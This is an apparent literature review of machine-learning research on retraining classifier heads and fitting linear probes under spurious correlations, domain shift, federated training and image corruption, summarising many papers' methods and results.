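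Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first tried to explain the gain by a difference between training and held-out features. In neural collapse, which can occur late in training, the features of all training examples in a class shrink towards their average. If the majority group dominates that average, the original head would be biased. Held-out features don't collapse this way, so a new head trained on them would have more varied points to fit. Gradient descent would then lead it towards the maximum-margin boundary, which leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples. In some settings, theory links that boundary to good worst-group accuracy.

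They tested both steps and rejected both. Their measure of collapse compares the spread of features within classes with the spread between class averages, and it reaches zero when collapse is complete. On four benchmarks it stayed well above zero, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps, and its values on held-out and training data were within a factor of ten of each other. For the second step, they compared each group's test accuracy with its smallest margin in the held-out set and found correlations from −0.14 to 0.53. The highest values, around 0.5 on CelebA, could reflect an effect, but they come from only three training runs. The new head had also not reached the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual training, so that solution can't explain the performance of heads trained for the usual time.

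Group balance was the explanation that fit the results. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, independently in the training and held-out sets, keeping the amount of data constant. A new head gave significant gains over ERM only when its held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and could do worse than ERM when it was less balanced. As the ratios changed, worst-group accuracy after retraining closely followed that of ERM networks, with average correlations above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, though the pattern was less regular on CelebA. With the benchmarks' natural imbalance and no class balancing, a new head was no better than ERM on any of the four datasets.

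Balancing the classes can also do much to balance the groups, because the rarest groups often belong to the rarer class. The table below shows how much, based on the group sizes that LaBonte and colleagues list. The second and third columns give the smallest group's share of the validation data, from which they drew their held-out sets, before and after giving each class equal weight. The last two columns give their worst-group accuracies.

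| Dataset | Smallest group's share | Share after balancing classes | Class-balanced new head | Group-balanced new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11.1% | 25.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CivilComments | 4.7% | 18.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 3.0% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 0.7% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

With full balance, each group would make up 25% of the data in the first three datasets, which have four groups, and 16.7% in MultiNLI, which has six. (The CivilComments scores are higher than Kirichenko and colleagues' because they are computed over four groups instead of sixteen overlapping ones.) Balancing the classes fully balances the groups on Waterbirds, because the validation images already have equal numbers of each background within each class, and it nearly does so on CivilComments. On both datasets, the class-balanced head matches or nearly matches the group-balanced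 one. On CelebA, blond men still make up only 3% of the data after class balancing, and the class-balanced head scores 13 points lower than the group-balanced one. On MultiNLI the classes were already equal, so balancing them changes nothing.

The comparison with ERM also made the gain from retraining the last layer look larger than it was. Hill and colleagues point out that LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes in ERM by drawing examples from the rarer classes more often, which severely degrades worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments during long training. The new head was therefore compared with a weak baseline. But retraining the head of such a network on class-balanced data could recover the accuracy of the best class-balanced ERM network. This suggests that the upsampling had damaged mainly the head, and that the features could still support a much better one.

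Another method balances groups without knowing them. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network on 80% of the training data and refit its head on the other 20%, giving example i a weight proportional to

β · exp(−γ p̂ᵢ)

where p̂ᵢ is the probability that the original network gave to the correct class, β is one divided by the number of examples in that class, and γ sets how strongly the method favours badly predicted examples. A further penalty keeps the new head close to the old one. With γ = 0, only the class weights remain. With γ = 4.4, an example whose correct class got a probability of 0.05 counts about 60 times as much as one that got 0.99. Since the network does worst on the rare groups, those groups gain most of the weight. On Waterbirds with γ = 4.4, the four groups ended up with 23%, 15%, 31% and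 31% of the total.

Automatic reweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 90.4% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 82.0% on CelebA, while group-balanced heads scored 92.9% and 88.3%. The shortfall on CelebA comes from the weights. The second-worst group there has 14 times as many images as the worst, so giving more weight to badly predicted images mostly gives more weight to the larger group. Qiu and colleagues trained a small network to find the best weights from the predictions and class labels, but it couldn't balance the groups either. When they used true group labels to set the weights, the same encoder reached about 86%. The error left by automatic reweighting on CelebA could therefore partly be recovered, but a researcher without group labels would have attributed it to the features.

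The method still uses some group labels to choose γ and the penalty strength, but sometimes very few. On Waterbirds, five labelled validation examples gave nearly the full gain, while a group-balanced head fitted to the same five did worse than ERM. On a chest X-ray task where the spurious feature was which of two collections an image came from, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 4.4% to 56.0%, and a group-balanced head reached only 59.8%.

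### When the core feature is weak or noisy

All these methods assume that ERM learns the core feature well enough for a linear head to use. Hill and colleagues call this assumption theoretically unexplained. Recent theory supports it in some conditions and contradicts it in others. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network trained on strings of +1s and −1s. The class depends on whether the first two entries differ, a pattern that no linear classifier can read from the input. The third entry is the spurious feature and equals the class label in all but a small fraction of examples.

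LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if the minority fraction shrinks fast enough as the strings get longer, the network learns the spurious feature first and the core feature stays suppressed. Accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group, even with enough examples to learn the core feature if the spurious one were absent. This resembles the cars and trucks at 100% correlation, where the features gave a new head little information about the core feature. When the minority fraction stays constant, as with the 5% in Waterbirds, they have only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature as well, in neurons separate from those that encode the spurious feature. This separation makes reweighting by a new head possible.

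Noise in the core feature can have a similar effect at moderate correlations. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, studied a two-layer linear network that predicts a number from core and spurious features. Core noise, with variance η²core, is the part of the label that the core feature can't predict. Spurious noise, with variance η²spu, is the random variation of the spurious feature around the label. The predictor with the lowest training loss gives the core feature the weight

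α = η²spu / (η²core + η²spu)

and the spurious feature the weight 1 − α. With little core noise, α is close to 1 and the network learns mostly the core feature. If the core noise has three times the variance of the spurious noise, α is 1/4. A network with few features may then combine the two in roughly that proportion. The new head has to scale up the combination to recover the core signal, and this also amplifies the spurious part, which is pure noise once the correlation breaks.

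Ye and colleagues proved that when the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the error after retraining approaches at most (1 + η²core/η²spu) times the lowest possible error. When the core noise is larger, they proved a lower bound on the error, and the excess over the lowest possible error can grow with the same ratio. Waterbirds is a favourable case by this account, because the bird determines the label exactly, while the background disagrees with the label in 5% of images.

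To test the prediction, they added core noise by changing a share of the labels in the data for both training and retraining, and kept the test labels correct. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy after retraining fell from 95.0% with no core noise to 87.6% with 10%. (They counted only two groups, one per background, so these scores aren't comparable with the ones above.) Compared with fitting a new head on the pretrained encoder, training the encoder on Waterbirds improved accuracy by 1.8 points without core noise but reduced it by 5.5 points with 10%. Training was already harmful at 6% core noise, just above the 5% spurious noise. On CelebA, training still helped, but the benefit fell from 2.5 points to 0.5.

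The drop in performance on Waterbirds comes from the encoder, because a new head does better on the pretrained encoder without fine-tuning. Freeze then Train, proposed by Ye and colleagues, keeps some of the pretrained features fixed and trains the rest with ERM. It chooses the fixed features with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation without using labels. With 10% core noise it reached 92.4%, but using only the fixed features reached 93.1%. That may be particular to Waterbirds, where the pretrained features are already excellent.

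Label noise can also hurt methods that upweight badly predicted examples, because they can't tell a mislabelled example from one in a rare group. Just Train Twice, an older method that retrains the whole network with extra weight on its own mistakes, fell from 93.3% to 78.6% in the same Waterbirds tests. Automatic feature reweighting relies on a similar signal and could have the same weakness, although it changes only the head.

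### When a new head still depends on the spurious feature

A retrained last layer may have high worst-group accuracy and still use the spurious feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied deep feature reweighting to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch next to them, and none of the malignant ones did. They pasted patches onto malignant images to create the missing group for retraining and testing.

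| Group | ERM head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one where the ERM model did worst, and accuracy on that group rises by 21 points. The usual measure, the lowest accuracy in any group, rises by 13 points, from 64.4% to 77.7%, because benign lesions without a patch become the worst group. Part of the gain comes from moving the boundary towards the benign class, which catches more malignant lesions but misclassifies more benign ones, though that might be worthwhile in medical use.

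The patch also still affects the new head's accuracy, which is 18 points higher with a patch for benign lesions and 13 points higher for malignant ones. If the head ignored the patch, accuracy within each class should be about the same with and without one. The increase in both classes is perhaps because the encoder can tell pasted patches from real ones. Le and colleagues looked for the cause in individual features, using maps of the image regions that activate each one. Some features responded to the lesion, others to the patch, and a third group to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when there was one. The new head kept features of this third kind.

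They note that such maps can be inaccurate and that one dataset doesn't settle the question. The retraining set also had only 240 images, and the ℓ1 penalty set 96% of the new head's weights to zero (65% on Waterbirds). A larger set might have produced a better head on the same features.

A linear head can still isolate core information when features are mixed. If one feature equals core plus spurious and another equals the spurious part alone, subtracting the second from the first leaves the core. To measure whether enough such combinations exist, Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, used Dominoes images, which stack cars, trucks and other objects with handwritten digits. They replaced the object with one from another image and recorded how much the network's output changed, then did the same with the digit. The core effect percentage is the object's share of the combined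 change, averaged over images.

| Model | Core effect percentage |
|---|---|
| ERM, trained without the spurious correlation | 95.6% |
| ERM, trained with it | 69.9% |
| New head | 81.6% |
| New head with an extra layer before it | 83.0% |
| New head and retrained last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| New head and attention pooling | 95.2% |

A new head removed less than half of the excess dependence on the digit. Adding a nonlinear layer helped very little, so the head's linearity wasn't the main limitation. Chew and Wang attribute this limitation to global average pooling, which many image networks use to produce the penultimate features by averaging each feature over all positions in the image. Before pooling, the same feature may respond to the object in one place and to the digit in another, and the two responses can still be distinguished by position. Averaging merges them into one number.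 Chew and Wang replace the plain average with a weighted one. A small attention module, trained together with the new head on the balanced data, computes the weights for each image. With this change, the core effect was nearly the same as in a network that had never been trained on the correlation.

The result implies that some of the error remaining after retraining arises in the encoder's last step and that the layer just before it still has the information. This agrees with reports that earlier layers often work better under shift. Dominoes suits this method unusually well because the core and spurious parts never overlap in the image. Weighting by position couldn't separate an object from a spurious feature such as its texture, which occupies the same positions.

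The method for fitting the new head can also leave it partly dependent on the spurious feature. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual penalty on squared weights favours directions in which the features vary a lot. If one direction has 25 times the variance of another, the penalty for using it is 25 times smaller for the same effect on the scores. If the background accounts for much of the variation in the features, the head will tend to use it more than it should. Whitening removes this preference by rescaling and decorrelating the features so that every direction has the same variance.

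Whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of a head fitted to Waterbirds features without group labels by 13.5 points. It also improved group-balanced heads and automatic feature reweighting on Waterbirds, so the original versions of both methods had left some recoverable error. On CelebA and MultiNLI, whitening made no significant difference to either method. Holstege and colleagues suggest that these methods had already reduced the preference for high-variance directions on those datasets, and that the negation words in MultiNLI may not be a high-variance feature.

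## Probes trained on labelled data from an unseen domain

When a spurious correlation breaks, the new inputs still come from subgroups in the training data, but in different proportions. A new domain is a harder test of the encoder because it contains a kind of input missing from the fine-tuning data, such as sketches when the network was fine-tuned on photos, paintings and cartoons. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested how much of the error in such a domain comes from the head.

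### Splitting the error between head and encoder

They used image datasets from DomainBed, a benchmark suite that standardizes training and testing across domains. They set aside one domain of each dataset as the unseen domain and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the others with empirical risk minimization (ERM). They then froze the encoder and fitted a new head to labelled images from every domain, including the unseen one. For comparison, they also trained networks in two other ways.

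| Network | Encoder's training data | Head's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Training domains | Training domains |
| New head | Training domains | All domains |
| Trained on everything | All domains | All domains |

Rosenfeld and colleagues call the use of labels from the unseen domain "cheating", since a real system wouldn't have them. But they tested every network on images it hadn't trained on, by randomly splitting each domain's images into 80% for training and 20% for testing.

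The new head was roughly 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than ERM with heavy regularization, the best ordinary training method of the time. It usually came close to the network trained on everything and sometimes beat it. On a few domains it was about 5 points behind.

This design also separates the sources of the remaining error, which a target probe alone can't do. The network trained on all the domains faces no shift, so its errors come from the difficulty of the task, the amount of data or the training method. The gap between that network and the new head is what the encoder loses by not having trained on the unseen domain. This gap was small on most domains, and even at 5 points it was well below the 10 to 15 points that came from the head.

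A better training method might produce better features than those of the network trained on everything, so that network's accuracy isn't an upper limit. Careful tuning could also have improved the new head's accuracy, since Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted it for a fixed 3,000 gradient steps without a validation set.

### Controls for pretraining and width

A ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate features, so a linear head on them might do well whatever the network had learned during fine-tuning. To check, Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted the same kind of head to the pretrained encoder without fine-tuning it, again using labels from every domain. That head did not reliably perform well, so fine-tuning on photos, paintings and cartoons must have made the classes easier to decode in sketches too. The evidence from Waterbirds is weaker, because a new head on the pretrained encoder came within 5 points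 of the fine-tuned one.

Narrowing the last feature layer lowered accuracy to varying degrees for all the methods, although it raised accuracy in some cases. The new head still outperformed ordinary training, but by less as the layer became much narrower. For the pretrained encoder, reducing the width with a random projection lowered accuracy dramatically.

Part of the recoverable error therefore depends on having many features. This may be because a wide layer is more likely to contain a direction that tracks the class in the unseen domain, even if the source head gives it little weight. A wide layer may also make it easier for a joint head to identify the domain and correct an offset. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

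### Why the source head misses

The cosine similarities for PACS and VLCS showed that the best linear heads for individual domains can point in different directions. The table averages these similarities over the choice of unseen domain and adds Office-Home, which contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles, from clip art to photos. It also gives the accuracy on unseen domains of two heads that Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted without target labels, one with ordinary ERM and the other with their own method, Domain-Adjusted Regression (DARE).

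| Dataset | Cosine, original features | Cosine, whitened features | ERM head | DARE head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.90 | 83.9% | 84.9% |
| Office-Home | 0.63 | 0.69 | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| VLCS | 0.27 | 0.65 | 77.9% | 77.7% |

Whitening can make the heads for different domains agree. Suppose every input depends on two hidden quantities, a and b, which are independent and standard normal, and the class is positive whenever a + b is above zero. The encoder outputs (2a, b/2) in one domain and (a/2, 2b) in the other. The perfect head has weights (½, 2) in the first domain and (2, ½) in the second, and the cosine between them is 0.47. Each head misclassifies 23% of the inputs from the other domain. Dividing every feature by its standard deviation within its own domain turns both outputs into (a, b), so a single head with equal weights classifies every input in both domains correctly.

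Whitening does the same for features that are also correlated with each other. It replaces the feature vector x from domain e by

Σₑ^(−1/2) (x − μₑ)

where μₑ is the mean of that domain's features and Σₑ is their covariance matrix. Estimating both takes no labels, but it does take data from the domain, and a model meeting a new domain has none at first.

DARE works around this gap. It fits one weight matrix β to the training domains by minimizing

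Σₑ Eₑ[ ℓ(βᵀ Σₑ^(−1/2) x, y) ]

subject to softmax(βᵀ Σₑ^(−1/2) μₑ) = (1/k, …, 1/k) for every training domain e

where ℓ is the logistic loss, y is the label and k is the number of classes. The constraint requires the head to give every class the same probability at each domain's average feature vector. The position of a domain's mean then has no effect on the predictions, so there is no need to subtract the unknown mean of the new domain. For the unknown covariance, DARE uses the average of the training domains' whitening matrices. This guess was close to the true matrix for almost every domain, with a relative squared error below 0.1, but the error was 0.22 for the sketches in PACS.

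The constraint stops the head from using any direction along which the training domains' means differ. With three training domains, that is at most three directions out of 2,048, so the head loses little information. But if a new domain's mean shifts in some other direction, the constraint does not correct the offset.

DARE's gains are small next to the 10 to 15 points that target labels provide. On DomainNet, a much larger dataset with six styles, it beat the ERM head by 2.3 points on average, but an ERM head that gave the larger domains less weight beat the same baseline by 1.9. On VLCS, whitening more than doubled the agreement between heads without improving accuracy. When unlabelled images from the new domain are available, DARE can use that domain's own covariance, but this version did no better than existing adaptation methods. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect there was too little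 data. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, far more than the number of images in a typical domain.

Low cosines between separately fitted heads also exaggerate how badly one head performs across several domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues use them to explain why a single linear classifier does poorly across domains, yet their new head is a single linear classifier that did well on every domain. Noise from fitting heads separately to small domains may explain part of this mismatch.

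The effect of tilting a head also depends on how the features are spread. If each class were a round cloud, a head tilted by an angle θ from the best direction would keep a share cos θ of the separation between the classes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared this prediction with the results of moving probes from a base language model to a successor trained to imitate another model (distillation). The direction that the probes had to detect rotated by 30 to 35 degrees, but their scores changed by no more than about 0.01. Real features aren't round clouds, and a probe can tilt a long way in directions where they hardly vary without much effect on its scores.

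DARE assumes that one head fits every domain once whitening has removed the differences between them. The theory in *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) instead gives each domain its own best head on the class-relevant features and assumes that these heads change smoothly from one domain to the next. A future domain's best head is then predictable only if that domain resembles the training domains.

### The cost of making domains look alike

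Researchers in domain adaptation were measuring the error of a joint head before 2022. Their methods use labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and many train the encoder until an input's domain can no longer be predicted from its features. The joint error is the smallest sum of source and target error that a single head can achieve, and it is a term in a well-known bound on target error. In the two-coordinate example it is 23%, because the best a single head can do is make no errors in one domain and misclassify 23% of the other.

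In *Transferable Adversarial Training*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2019) measured how well a single classifier can separate the classes in both domains of VisDA-2017, where the source images are synthetic and the target images are real. They froze the features of three networks and fitted a new classifier to each, using labels from both domains. One network was an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 without adaptation, and the other two were adapted with DANN and MCD. DANN trains the encoder to fool a second network that tries to tell source features from target features. The joint error, which is the new classifier's combined error on both domains, was substantially higher for both adapted networks than for the ResNet-50. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the adaptation training, which they say damages class structure when it removes differences between domains.

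Using spectral analysis, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Transferability vs. Discriminability* that the few directions with the most variation accounted for most of what the domains had in common. Adversarial training favoured these at the expense of weaker directions that carry much of the information needed to tell classes apart. Penalizing the strongest directions during training improved accuracy on the target domain.

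Adversarial adaptation can still raise target accuracy. On Office-31, a dataset of office objects, Liu and colleagues list an average accuracy of 76.1% for the unadapted ResNet-50 and 82.7% for DANN. If DANN degrades the features there as it does on VisDA-2017, it lowers the recoverable error, because the source head fits the target features better, but makes the best possible joint head worse. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) constructs a case where the features are aligned and the source error is small, yet the classifier fails completely on the target. Liu and colleagues concluded that it is safer to leave the features alone and adapt only the classifier.

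*How does the Combined Risk Affect the Performance of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) proves that, up to a correction term, the source head's error on the target plus the target head's error on the source is at least twice the joint error. In the two-coordinate example, each head makes no errors on its own domain, and their errors on each other's domains add up to exactly 46%, twice the joint error of 23%.

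Measuring the joint error requires target labels, but class structure can be roughly estimated without them. *PAS* (Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester, 2026) uses a pretrained encoder to compute the distance from each target example to the average feature vector of every source class. If d₁ is the shortest distance and d₂ the second shortest, the example's score is (d₂ − d₁)/d₂, which is high when the example is much closer to one class than to any other. On four benchmarks, target accuracy after adaptation tended to be higher for encoders and source domains with higher average scores. Adaptation therefore seems to work best where the pretrained features already group the target examples around source classes. The score can't detect examples that are close to the wrong class.

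### Core features that ERM learns too weakly

Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed that ERM features may already be good enough and that research should focus on the head. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) argue in response, in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, that the encoder can still limit performance. They analysed a two-layer convolutional network trained on data with one core and one spurious feature. In their running example, the core feature agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain, while the spurious feature agrees 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other.

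They proved that ERM learns both features, but that the spurious one grows faster at every training step if it is the better predictor on average. The theorem is consistent with the success of last-layer retraining, but it also implies that the core feature may still be weak when training stops.

Chen and colleagues then considered invariant risk minimization (IRM), a training method that looks for features for which the same head is optimal in every training domain. They proved that the usual form of IRM can't learn new features in their model. In experiments, its performance under shift depended heavily on how long the network had been trained with ERM beforehand.

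Some of Rosenfeld and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In earlier work that trained the whole network, IRM did 5 to 10 points worse than ERM on some DomainNet domains. When Rosenfeld and colleagues trained IRM on frozen ERM features, it beat the ERM head by about 2 points on average. But the gain probably had little to do with invariance, because accuracy fell as they strengthened the IRM penalty, and weighting the domains by size did about as well.

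A weak core feature harms a target probe much less than a source head. If the core feature is ten times smaller than it could be, a probe can multiply its weight by ten, provided there are enough labels and noise in the same direction isn't large. The usual penalty on squared weights discourages this, as it does for any low-variance direction, so the probe needs more data or a weaker penalty. Training on source data doesn't lead the source head to make this correction, because the spurious feature already predicts the labels there. A probe can therefore score well on a new domain even when the features make the right head very hard to find from source data alone.

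Chen and colleagues' remedy, FeAT, changes the encoder. It repeatedly divides the training set into examples that the network classifies correctly and examples that it gets wrong, then trains the network to learn new features from the second set while keeping the features that work on the first. Several methods for handling shift did better with the resulting features on a coloured-digit dataset and on six datasets of real-world shifts. This is compatible with the 10 to 15 points that Rosenfeld and colleagues recovered by changing only the head, because they trained the head with target labels, whereas FeAT improves features for methods that don't have those labels.

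### Foundation models in new domains

Since 2022, many classifiers have been linear probes on foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data for many uses. Often nobody fine-tunes the encoder. The source head is then a probe fitted in one domain, and the recoverable error is how much a probe fitted in the new domain would reduce the error there.

For language models, a probe trained on labelled data from the test domain can do much better than one trained elsewhere. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) compared probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, using AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one (0.5 is chance). For a probe on the model's hidden states, AUROC was 0.299 lower when the probe was trained on another dataset instead of the one under test. A probe on the entropy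 of the model's attention patterns did about as well when trained and tested on the same dataset, but its AUROC fell by only 0.131 when it was trained on another.

Hidden states evidently contain information about correctness in each domain, but the best direction for reading it changes between domains. Attention entropy is less affected by the change of domain because its relation to correctness is roughly known in advance: higher entropy suggests a less settled answer. In a new domain, the transferred entropy probe did no better than a plain average of the entropies, which required no training.

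The loss depends on what changes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) fitted probes for the truth of answers to medical questions. The probe's direction stayed largely intact when the register (style of language) changed, but a change of corpus broke it, even between two collections of exam questions. Two sources that seem to a person to be the same domain can therefore need different heads.

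In vision, a probe's direction can partly transfer to a new domain even when its scale does not. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) trained probes on images in one visual style and tested them on images in another. The encoder was DINOv3, which was trained without labels on about 1.7 billion images, and the probes predicted numerical properties behind each image. Their predictions correlated with the true values at 0.38 in one direction of transfer and 0.53 in the other, compared with 0.07 and 0.10 for an encoder with random weights. But the raw predictions were far worse than guessing the average every time, because feature scales differ between the styles. Recalibrating the output corrects the scale, but even at a correlation of 0.53, a perfectly rescaled prediction explains only about 28% of the variance.

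Other recent results suggest that more of the failure comes from the encoder. *Stranger Things* (2026) studied objects that appear without their typical neighbours. A standard linear probe on DINOv3 had a gap of 23.9 points between typical and atypical scenes. Training the head on images with pasted-in objects, which breaks up the usual combinations, reduced the gap to between 6.0 and 9.2 points, a reduction of 62% to 75%. *Stranger Things* attributes the rest to the frozen features, in which an object and its usual surroundings may be too entangled for a linear head to separate. That explanation is plausible but uncertain, because pasted images are only a substitute for labelled examples of real atypical scenes. More pretraining data didn't narrow the standard probe's gap, which was 19.3 points on the first DINO model and 21.5 on the second.

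The weakest result for frozen features comes from medical imaging. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) compared ways of adapting a foundation model to a medical task, and the linear probe scored lowest, with an AUC of 59.5% where chance is 50%. The probe was trained on labels from the task itself, so a misplaced source boundary can't explain the failure. This case resembles the control in which Rosenfeld and colleagues probed an encoder that had not been fine-tuned on related domains.

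Fine-tuning doesn't always help, however. With a pretrained ResNet-50, *Feature-Space Planes Searcher* (2025) reached 80.0% target accuracy by training only the classifier, and accuracy fell when it also trained the last block of layers or the whole network. Fine-tuning on source data can make the classes easier to decode in a new domain but still produce a worse classifier there, because the source head comes to rely on properties specific to the source data.

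The 2022 finding therefore still describes much of how probes behave under shift, especially in language models, where a new head recovers a lot of accuracy. It doesn't extend to every pretrained encoder. The original result was for encoders fine-tuned on several related domains, and in current models without such training, the classes in the new domain are sometimes not linearly decodable.

### A head that fails without a new domain

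A gap between head and probe can also arise when the inputs haven't changed. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. The most common method is federated averaging, in which each device trains its own copy and a server averages the weights. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, among ten simulated devices. Lower values of a parameter α gave each device a more uneven mix of classes. The devices' combined data matched the test data, so there was no new domain.

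| Spread of classes | Model's own head | Head fine-tuned on 200 images | Linear probe on full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 68.3% | 65.9% | 68.5% |
| α = 0.5 | 63.8% | 64.0% | 67.5% |
| α = 0.2 | 55.5% | 60.9% | 66.9% |
| α = 0.05 | 43.1% | 53.3% | 64.7% |

From the even spread to the most uneven one, the model's own accuracy fell by 25.2 points and the probe's by 3.8, so about 85% of the added error was in the head. The likely cause is that a device with no cat images learns to score cats low on every image, and averaging carries this bias into the shared head. At α = 0.05 the shared model recognized none of the cats or deer but 82% of the birds. Here uneven training distorts the head and leaves the features mostly usable, whereas under domain shift the features move away from a fixed head. The probe's advantage alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

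The study also interprets the fine-tuned head's 53.3%, which is 15 points below the evenly trained model, as a sign that the encoder has deteriorated. But most of that gap seems to have another source, since the study's own probe reached 64.7% on the same features with more labels. The fine-tuned head was trained on 20 images per class for about 65 gradient steps, and the same procedure lowered even the evenly trained model's score by 2.4 points.

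Another test in the study isolates a small subnetwork for each class and measures how often it recognizes that class. The subnetworks for cats and deer scored 100%, although the full model recognized neither. This is weaker evidence than the probe because the score ignores false alarms, so a subnetwork that labelled every image "cat" would also score 100%. A more convincing check used a dictionary fitted to both the α = 0.05 model and the evenly trained one to translate the first model's features into the second's feature space. The evenly trained model's head then classified 59.0% of the images correctly, compared with 43.1% for the α = 0.05 model's own head on the original features.

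## Image corruption and the layers where class structure is lost

So far, a new head has helped least on corrupted images. But Kirichenko and colleagues trained the head they tested on ImageNet-C without target labels, and they used only penultimate-layer features. A linear classifier trained with target labels, or on features from another layer, might do better.

### Probes at every depth

Uselis and Oh tested both possibilities in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*. They froze trained networks, fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer's output, and compared the best earlier layer with the penultimate one. Their corrupted images came from CIFAR-10C and CIFAR-100C, which apply ImageNet-C-style corruptions to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photos. They used only the highest severity, and fitted the classifiers on half of each corrupted test set and tested them on the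 other half.

With target labels, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat the penultimate layer by 6.3 points on CIFAR-10C, 1.6 on CIFAR-100C and 16.8 on CMNIST, a set of coloured digits where colour predicts the label in the training data but not in the test data. On vision transformers, the corresponding differences were only 1.3, −0.2 and 1.1 points.

The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10C for probes at the last four depths. The nonlinear probe has one hidden layer of 512 units.

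| Features probed | ResNet-18, linear | ResNet-18, nonlinear | Transformer, linear | Transformer, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers before penultimate | 74.6% | 75.1% | 73.5% | 75.5% |
| Two layers before penultimate | 75.7% | 75.7% | 75.2% | 77.1% |
| One layer before penultimate | 70.8% | 71.3% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| Penultimate | 70.3% | 71.0% | 74.7% | 74.5% |

A target probe on the ResNet's penultimate features still misclassifies 29.7% of the images. Two layers earlier, the error is 24.3%. The penultimate features are a function of those earlier features, so at least 5.4 points of the remaining error come from processing inside the encoder, not from damage to the image. A curved boundary doesn't help much either, since the nonlinear probe gains only 0.7 points on the penultimate features. (The overall gain of 6.3 points is probably larger than 5.4 because it allows a different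 best layer for each corruption.)

Uselis and Oh checked whether earlier layers score higher only because they have more features. The ResNet's best layer outputs 4,096 features, and the outputs then shrink to 2,048 and 512. When they used principal component analysis to compress every layer to 512 dimensions, the best layer still scored 74.6%, compared with 69.9% for the penultimate features. They chose the best layer by its test accuracy, which slightly favours the earlier layers, but with thousands of test images this bias is too small to explain a gap of about 5 points.

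The layer sizes also suggest where the loss happens. They match the outputs of the network's third and fourth groups of residual blocks and its final average pooling. Accuracy before compression is 75.3% after the third group, 70.4% after the fourth and 69.9% after pooling, so nearly all the loss occurs in the fourth group. On the Dominoes images, by contrast, Chew and Wang recovered most of the lost core information by replacing the pooling step.

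### Earlier layers with source labels only

In a second setting, Uselis and Oh fitted the probes to the original training data and used target data only to choose the layer. Using the best layer instead of the penultimate one raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10C by 2 to 5 points, depending on the network. The gains were much larger for broken correlations, measured by worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Source labels, penultimate | Source labels, best earlier layer | Group-balanced labels, penultimate | Group-balanced labels, best earlier layer |
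|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% | 88.6% | 89.7% |

(MultiCelebA, a version with several spurious features, shows a similar pattern, with a rise from 20.8% to 46.0% using source labels.)

On CelebA, moving to an earlier layer added 26 points when the probe was trained only on source labels, but 1.1 points when it was trained on group-balanced ones. The penultimate features must therefore still distinguish blond men from other men almost as well as the earlier features do. The earlier layer helps because a linear classifier trained on source data learns a better boundary there. Earlier layers also helped more when target labels were scarce. With at most 3% of the group-balanced data, the gain was 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA.

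Uselis and Oh conclude that the penultimate layer lacks information that earlier layers have, and that its features are too specialized to the training distribution. The results on CIFAR-10C and CMNIST support the first claim, and the CelebA result mainly supports the second. Both claims are useful in practice, but only missing information raises the remaining error.

Their explanation is that earlier layers change less under shift. To measure the change, they take all examples of one group, such as blond men, and compute the average squared distance between training and test examples in a layer's feature space. They divide this by the average squared distance between the training examples themselves. The sensitivity score is

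sensitivity = |1 − D(train, test) / D(train, train)|

A score of 0 means that test examples are as far from the training examples as the training examples are from each other. On CelebA and MultiCelebA, the score for minority groups was much higher in the penultimate layer than in earlier layers.

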